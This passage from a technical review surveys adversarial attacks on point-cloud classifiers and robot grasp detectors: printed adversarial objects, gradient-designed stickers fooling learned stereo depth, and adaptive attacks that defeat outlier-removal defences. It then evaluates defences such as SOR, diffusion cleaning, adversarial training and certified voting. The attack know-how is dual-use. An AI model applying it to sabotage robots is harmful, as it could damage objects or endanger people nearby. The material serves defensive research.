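| Attack | Success on points from the digital surface | Success after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Surface version of GeoA³ | 19.65% | 11 of 15 chosen successes |
| Mesh Attack | 90.23% | 12 of 15 chosen successes |
| Miao and colleagues, EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| Miao and colleagues, MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% |

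GeoA³, the attack from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019), succeeded in every case when the classifier received the altered points directly. The paper's surface version is meant to deform the object rather than just rearrange points, but it succeeded in only 19.65% of cases after software fitted a surface to the points and sampled new ones from it. Most of the drop in success therefore occurred before printing, when the new points replaced the optimised ones. Mesh Attack avoids the surface-fitting step by optimising the surface directly.

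The first two rows can't be compared directly with the last two, because the researchers printed only objects whose digital attacks had worked. If those 15 objects were typical, about 14% of all attempts with GeoA³'s surface version would still work after printing, and about 72% with Mesh Attack. With 15 objects, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of successful digital attacks that still work after printing are wide, about 45–92% for GeoA³ and 52–96% for Mesh Attack.

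Miao and colleagues printed 50 objects for each method. Their rates are not multiples of 2%, so they may have averaged over several point samples from each scan. The losses of four and two percentage points are well within the uncertainty for 50 objects. The results suggest that a smooth shape can keep nearly all of its effect when a good scanner captures it, but they don't show that MaxOT loses less than EOT.

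All three groups used dedicated 3D scanners, which are usually much more precise than a robot's depth camera and can combine many views. Because classifiers rescale their input, an attacker can also print a larger object to make the scanner's noise relatively smaller, but can't do this when the object has to fit in a gripper. These survival rates therefore probably overestimate how often an attack would survive on a tabletop robot, and none of the tests measured a 6-DoF detector before and after a rescan.

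### How grasp detectors cope with ordinary noise

Detectors trained on GraspNet-1Billion learn from real depth images, so they have already seen a camera's ordinary errors. Wu and colleagues list results for both cameras in the benchmark. These are the averages of AP on seen, similar and novel objects:

| Detector | Azure Kinect | RealSense |
|---|---|---|
| GPD | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| PointNetGPD | 20.9 | 19.3 |
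| GraspNet-1Billion baseline | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Scale-Balanced Grasp | 35.4 | 44.9 |
| GSNet | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| EconomicGrasp | 44.6 | 51.6 |

The three oldest detectors did slightly better with the Kinect and the newer ones clearly better with the RealSense, so neither camera is better for grasping overall. Noise alone can't explain the gaps, because the cameras also differ in viewpoint, field of view and the kinds of errors they produce. A controlled test would run the same detector on clean rendered depth images and on the same images with simulated noise.

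Ordinary sensor noise rarely leaves these detectors without a good grasp. Wu and colleagues counted the test images of seen objects in which none of the top 50 grasps would hold at μ = 0.2, and found 36 among 7,680 for EconomicGrasp and 109 for GSNet. An attacker who wants to remove every good grasp therefore has to cause a failure that real sensor errors almost never cause. But robustness to random errors doesn't imply robustness to deliberately chosen ones, as Zheng and colleagues' deletion attack on PointNet showed.

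### Learned depth as part of the sensor

When a neural network computes depth, it becomes part of the sensor function Λ, so an attack has to pass through it before it reaches the grasp detector. In Murali and colleagues' GraspGen set-up, for example, FoundationStereo computes the depth that the grasp network receives.

A stereo-matching network might smooth a small bump away. With a focal length of 640 pixels and a baseline of 50 mm, a 1 mm bump changes the disparity by about 0.13 pixels at 0.5 m and 0.03 pixels at 1 m. A network that has learned that most surfaces are smooth could treat such a small change as a matching error. But it could also help the attacker by preserving the bump better than older software does, if it matches fine detail more accurately.

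Unlike older matching software, a learned stereo network also has trained weights that an attacker can exploit. The attacker can compute how each pixel of the two camera images affects the depth, and then how that depth affects the grasp scores. They could use those gradients to design a flat sticker that the network reconstructs as a bump. To work on a real robot, the sticker would have to produce the same false shape from different viewpoints and under the camera's projected dots.

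Zhou and colleagues also fooled learned stereo matching with lamps, but their beams were a far stronger disturbance than a millimetre of relief. Nobody appears to have tested whether FoundationStereo, or the stereo and depth networks released since, preserves a small adversarial bump, or whether a 6-DoF detector still fails on the resulting depth data.

As a simple first test, an experimenter could print plates with bumps of 1 to 5 mm, record them with one stereo camera, and compute depth from the same image pairs with both conventional matching and a learned network. Comparing the recovered heights with the real ones would show how much each method smooths the bumps. A bump designed for conventional matching might fail only because it was not adapted to the learned network, so the experimenter would then have to optimise a new attack through that network.

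## Defences and how well they hold

Sensor noise alone stops some attacks that use very small perturbations. Defences try to stop attacks by deleting suspicious points, rebuilding the surface, retraining the network or checking the chosen grasp. Researchers developed nearly all of the methods below for classifiers and report no grasp results, so any loss of performance these methods would cause in a 6-DoF detector has to be inferred from how they change the point cloud.

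### Deleting outliers and random points

Robotics researchers used statistical outlier removal (SOR) to clean up 3D scans before anyone treated it as a security measure. For each point, the software computes dᵢ, the average distance to the point's k nearest neighbours, and keeps the point only if

dᵢ < mean(d) + α · σ(d),

where σ(d) is the standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, used k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose nine points on a surface have an average distance of 1 mm and a stray point has 11 mm. The mean is 2 mm and the standard deviation 3 mm, so the threshold is 5.3 mm and the filter deletes the stray point.

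A k-nearest-neighbour outlier filter would remove a single false depth pixel that makes the collision filter reject a grasp. But if the attacker changes three neighbouring pixels, each false point has two neighbours about 1 mm away, just like a point on a real surface. A larger k only forces the attacker to add a larger cluster.

Random subsampling deletes points without judging them. *DUP-Net* compares it with SOR, and with SOR followed by a network that adds points back, which is the full DUP-Net defence. These are PointNet's accuracies on ModelNet40:

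| Attack | No defence | 500 random points dropped | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifted points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| 200 deleted points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 43.7% |

Both deletion methods slightly worsen the effects of a deletion attack because they remove even more points. The upsampling network does better without running SOR first, at 48.1%.

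DUP-Net can also harm a network it wasn't designed for. DGCNN classified 91.2% of the shifted clouds correctly with no defence, but only 40.7% when DUP-Net denoised and upsampled them first. Its undefended accuracy was high because the attack had targeted PointNet. A grasp detector trained on raw depth data might be affected just as badly by upsampled clouds.

### Attackers who know about the filter

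In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) reduced DUP-Net's accuracy from 84.5% to zero using a simple way around its SOR filter. Zhou and colleagues had expected SOR to be hard to attack because no gradient passes through the decision to delete a point. At each step of the attack, Sun's team ran the filter, noted which points it kept, and computed gradients for those points through the upsampling network and the classifier.

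The attack had to become larger, with an average L2 distance of 1.62 instead of 0.77. But a plain projected gradient attack, which the original tests had missed, had already cut accuracy to 5.4% while moving each coordinate by at most 0.01, or 0.6 mm on a mug with a 60 mm radius.

The same researchers broke GvG-PointNet++, which predicts the object's centre from each local region and ignores regions whose prediction is far off. One of their attacks targeted only these predictions. If enough of them are wrong, the network discards so many genuine regions that too little remains to classify the object. A similar attack could make a filter in front of a grasp detector delete the part of the object that the robot should hold.

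These results show why testing a defence against an attacker unaware of it proves little. Suppose a stray point and a small cluster near the surface would both fool a network, but the search finds the stray point sooner. The filter deletes the stray point and the defence looks perfect, although the cluster would have worked. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) adds points very close to the surface, where SOR tends to keep them. Its attack was less effective than a rival attack against a filter that deletes the 200 points with the largest influence on the output. That filter assumes that altered points have large gradients, which *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) calls a "crude assumption".

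*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reported an attack that stayed effective after statistical outlier removal (SOR) and after the random removal of 500 points, while the success of other attacks dropped sharply. At least some of the paper's tests used only chairs.

Randomness can also reveal an attack. Zhang and colleagues run the classifier many times on randomly altered copies of a cloud and reject the cloud if the scores vary too much. At a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean clouds, the method caught 93% of attacks that added 32 points, 61% of those that shifted points and 54% of those that deleted 40. The researchers had picked the best settings for each kind of attack, which a robot could not do in advance.

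The paper's own defence-aware attack did not defeat the detector, but it was a weak test because it was designed only to lower the classifier's accuracy, not to reduce the variation in scores that the detector measures. The published results also repeat the same values for different versions of the detector, which suggests a copying error.

A grasp detector that samples its input at random could use a similar check by running five times and keeping only grasps that appear in at least three runs. If each run keeps one point in five, a single false point has only about a 6% chance of appearing in three or more runs. A bump of 100 points would have about 20 points in every run and pass easily. The check takes five times as long as a single run, and it may reject good grasps on thin parts, which have few points.

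### Reconstruction and diffusion-based cleaning

Some defences rebuild the surface instead of only deleting points. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) describes IF-Defense as adjusting the points until they fit a learned surface and are evenly distributed. PointDP adds a little random noise to the suspect cloud to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into plausible shapes.

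*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) tested this defence on six classifiers. Accuracy under attack averaged 75.9%, and accuracy on clean clouds fell by 4.9 percentage points. PointDP beat IF-Defense by 12.6 points on average, and the paper found IF-Defense vulnerable to stronger attacks than its designers had tried. PointDP's standard tests used attacks computed on the undefended classifiers, so the paper adds adaptive attacks. One of these targets the encoder, the network that summarises the suspect cloud to guide its reconstruction. An attacker who corrupts the summary can misdirect the reconstruction.

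*PCLD* (2024) applies diffusion cleaning to the classifier's input and at several layers inside it. The robustness of such defences is hard to establish because the cleaning is random and its gradients take a lot of computation. For images, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a comprehensive evaluation that found earlier work had overestimated the benefit. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a weakened image defence with nine diffusion steps took two days on two data-centre graphics processors, so a shorter evaluation may miss successful attacks and overestimate a defence's robustness.

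*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these defences, which needs no training. The method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the coordinates as signals on the resulting graph. It uses a wavelet transform to separate gradual changes along the surface from abrupt ones. It then scores each point by both how strongly its abrupt changes affect the classifier's loss and how unusual its spacing is. Finally, it deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points and smooths the next 9%.

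PWAVEP gave the highest accuracy in 29 of 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, and lowered accuracy on clean point clouds by about 1%. The results below are for DGCNN on ModelNet40 under Huang and colleagues' tangent-plane attack. A lower Chamfer distance is better.

| Cleaning method | Accuracy | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.52 |
| SOR | 61.8% | 2.67 |
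| Deleting points with few neighbours within a fixed radius | 58.5% | 5.81 |
| PointCVaR (deletes influential points) | 66.8% | 1.47 |
| Removing all abrupt changes | 75.7% | 2.71 |
| Ada3Diff (diffusion) | 75.7% | 0.61 |
| PWAVEP | 74.5% | 1.43 |

For grasping, the distance from the original cloud (last column) matters more than the accuracy, because a gripper has to close on the object's real surface, while a classifier can recognise a mug even from a distorted one. SOR restored the correct label for most objects but left the cloud further from the original than the attack had. PWAVEP barely moved the cloud back towards the original.

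Li and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier but report no attack that takes the cleaning into account. This omission matters because SOR still scores 61.8% in their 2026 table, even though an adaptive attack had reduced a defence built on SOR to zero six years earlier.

PWAVEP targets abrupt changes because, according to the theory behind it, they are harder to notice than gradual ones of the same energy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden will prefer them. But a depth camera blurs fine detail, so a shape attack through one needs wide, smooth relief. PWAVEP would probably leave much of that relief in place.

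Attackers can also target reconstruction networks. *PointCA* (2022) attacks networks that complete partly scanned shapes, and reports very large errors for most of them even after random sampling or outlier removal. A grasping system that reconstructs objects before choosing a grasp may therefore give an attacker another network to attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the current network at each training step, then trains it on the altered examples. The detector's structure stays the same, so it takes no extra time to run on the robot. Training takes several times longer, since an attack with seven gradient steps adds seven passes through the network for every ordinary one.

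Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that the result depends heavily on how the network pools its points. They attacked adversarially trained PointNets with up to 0.05 of movement per coordinate, or 3 mm on the mug:

| Pooling | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |

The best network used DeepSym, a learned pooling operation that sorts the values in each channel before combining them, and reached only 47.0% accuracy under attack.

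Two years later, *PointDP* cast doubt on such results. Attacks that used no gradients cut the accuracy of adversarially trained point-cloud networks to about 10%. Training had made the gradients misleading without removing the networks' errors, so an attacker could still find those errors by querying the network. This problem is known as gradient obfuscation.

Training labels are a further difficulty for grasp detectors. A digital attack leaves the object unchanged, so the original grasp labels remain correct. If the training imitates bumps and dents on real objects, someone has to recompute which grasps hold on each altered shape, because a detector trained on the original labels learns to ignore real obstacles.

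### Certified bounds

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. *PointCert* (2023) defines the limit as the number of points that an attacker may add, delete or modify, with no restriction on how far a point moves. It distinguishes deterministic guarantees, which always hold, from probabilistic ones, which have a small chance of being wrong.

*PointGuard* (2021) derives its certificates from random subsampling. The classifier labels many small random samples of the cloud, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. If an attacker modifies r of n points, a sample of k points contains none of them with probability about (1 − r/n)^k, provided k is much smaller than n. Samples with no modified points get the same label as before the attack.

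Take a cloud of 1,024 points and samples of 16, with the right label winning 90% of votes and the runner-up 5%. If 34 points change, about 42% of samples contain at least one of them. Even if all of those votes move to the runner-up, the right label still wins by 48% to 47%. With 35 changed points, the guarantee fails. (*PointGuard* proves a tighter version of this argument, which also covers added and deleted points.)

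Voting over random subsamples of the point cloud works badly for grasping. When a detector keeps 20,000 of 100,000 points in each sample, changing ten points affects 89% of the samples, so the vote guarantees nothing. To withstand a 100-point bump with the same voting margin, each sample could contain only about 550 points. Spread over half a square metre, they would be about 3 cm apart, too coarse to locate a mug handle or measure the tilt of the surface under a finger. The vote would also need a rule for when two slightly different poses count as the same grasp.

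### Removing the bump or the handle

No defence that uses only the point cloud can distinguish a 3 mm ridge added by an attacker from the 3 mm rim of a lid if the two produce identical points. A filter that removes the ridge will therefore also remove rims that the robot may need to grasp.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) can easily delete thin parts of an object. With k = 8 and points 1 mm apart, a point on a flat surface has an average neighbour distance of 1.2 mm. On a wire handle one pixel wide, the nearest neighbours all lie along the wire, so the average is 2.5 mm. If 1% of the points are on the handle, the threshold for α = 1.1 (the mean plus 1.1 standard deviations) is about 1.4 mm, and the filter deletes the whole handle. Uneven spacing in a real scan would raise the threshold, but thin parts would still be the most likely to be deleted.

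PWAVEP's fixed percentages could do similar harm. In a scene of 20,000 points, it would delete 200 even without an attack. At four sampled points per square centimetre, those 200 points cover 50 cm², a patch about 7 cm square. The deletions probably wouldn't all fall in one place, but the method favours influential points where the surface changes abruptly, and many graspable edges have such points.

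Smoothing also distorts estimates of the surface angle that determines whether the fingers slip. At the edge of a box, a plane fitted equally to the top and side is tilted 45 degrees from both faces, a much larger error than a grasp on a slippery object can tolerate.

Deleting a real bump from the point cloud can make matters worse because the gripper may hit it. A sensible compromise would be to give the network the cleaned cloud and check for collisions in the original. False points could still make the collision filter reject good grasps, but cleaning could no longer remove a real obstacle from its input.

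### Checks a robot can add

A robot can also gather information that isn't in the suspect point cloud. The checks below are proposals, except for one detector for colour attacks, and no published study seems to have tested them against depth attacks on a 6-DoF grasp detector.

A second camera would expose edits to a single image and many false points from reflections. If one camera reports a point 20 mm above the table, but the other measures the table through that same spot, the point is false. The tolerance has to allow for noise. If each view has an independent error of 0.6 mm, a limit of three standard deviations on the difference between views is about 2.5 mm. With an error of 1.6 mm, the limit is about 6.8 mm, so a 3 mm edit would pass.

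Adding camera views does not filter out a physical protrusion. In a physical test of their sparse attack, Tang and colleagues grouped the altered points into a small region, printed it as a patch and stuck it onto a printed object. PointNet misclassified the patched objects they rescanned, though the paper gives no success rate. Extra views would also fail to stop an attack using a transparent block that every camera measures as background, or an attacker who controls both camera feeds.

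A colour image may show a glass that the depth camera missed, but it also gives an attacker another input to alter. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) found that altering colour alone could defeat a network that used both colour and depth, and that the network was more vulnerable to changes in colour than in depth. Their defence compares the network's combined colour and depth features with the average for the predicted class and rejects the input if they are too far apart.

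They report that this detector improved robustness even against attacks designed to evade it, and did better than adversarial training. The patches changed only colour, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch a false depth reading. A robot could instead estimate depth from colour and compare it with the measurement, but the depth restoration network in *TransCG* was wrong by 12 mm on average on transparent surfaces, which would hide a 3 mm edit. Even a perfect comparison would miss a real bump, because the bump would also appear in the depth estimated from colour.

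In a **force-closure test**, the robot estimates the surface normals at both contacts and checks whether friction would hold the object, without using the network's score. This should reject a grasp that ranks first only because an attack inflated its score. The test also rejects some good grasps. With a true tilt of 5 degrees at each contact, a typical measurement error of 5 degrees and a friction coefficient of 0.2, about one sound grasp in five would fail.

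An attacker can pass a check of the contact geometry by editing the points under the fingers, where shifts of a millimetre can be enough to hide a badly tilted surface. The far contact may not be visible from a single view. The check also misses a hidden weight that twists the object, for the same reason that PointNetGPD missed failures on AdvGrasp's altered shapes.

**Touch and weight.** If the fingers close completely, they have missed the object. If the measured weight is wrong, the robot may have picked up the wrong item or lost part of its load. A robot with a slip sensor could squeeze harder when an object starts to slip, which might have saved both of the altered objects that the robot in AdvGrasp dropped. But squeezing harder may break a fragile object, and a heavier one may need more force than the gripper can apply. These checks also come too late if a finger has already struck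 an obstacle that the camera missed, and weight alone can't show that an attack has redirected the grasp to another object of the same mass.

A robot that fails to lift an object can try again. If each attempt fails independently half the time, three attempts all fail in only 12.5% of cases. Under attack, the failures may not be independent, because the robot can choose the same bad grasp from the same misleading point cloud every time. It should therefore exclude poses close to the failed one and rescan from another direction. Retrying would still fail against a protrusion that blocks every good grasp, and it wouldn't stop an attack meant only to waste time. It also doesn't help if the first failure broke the object.
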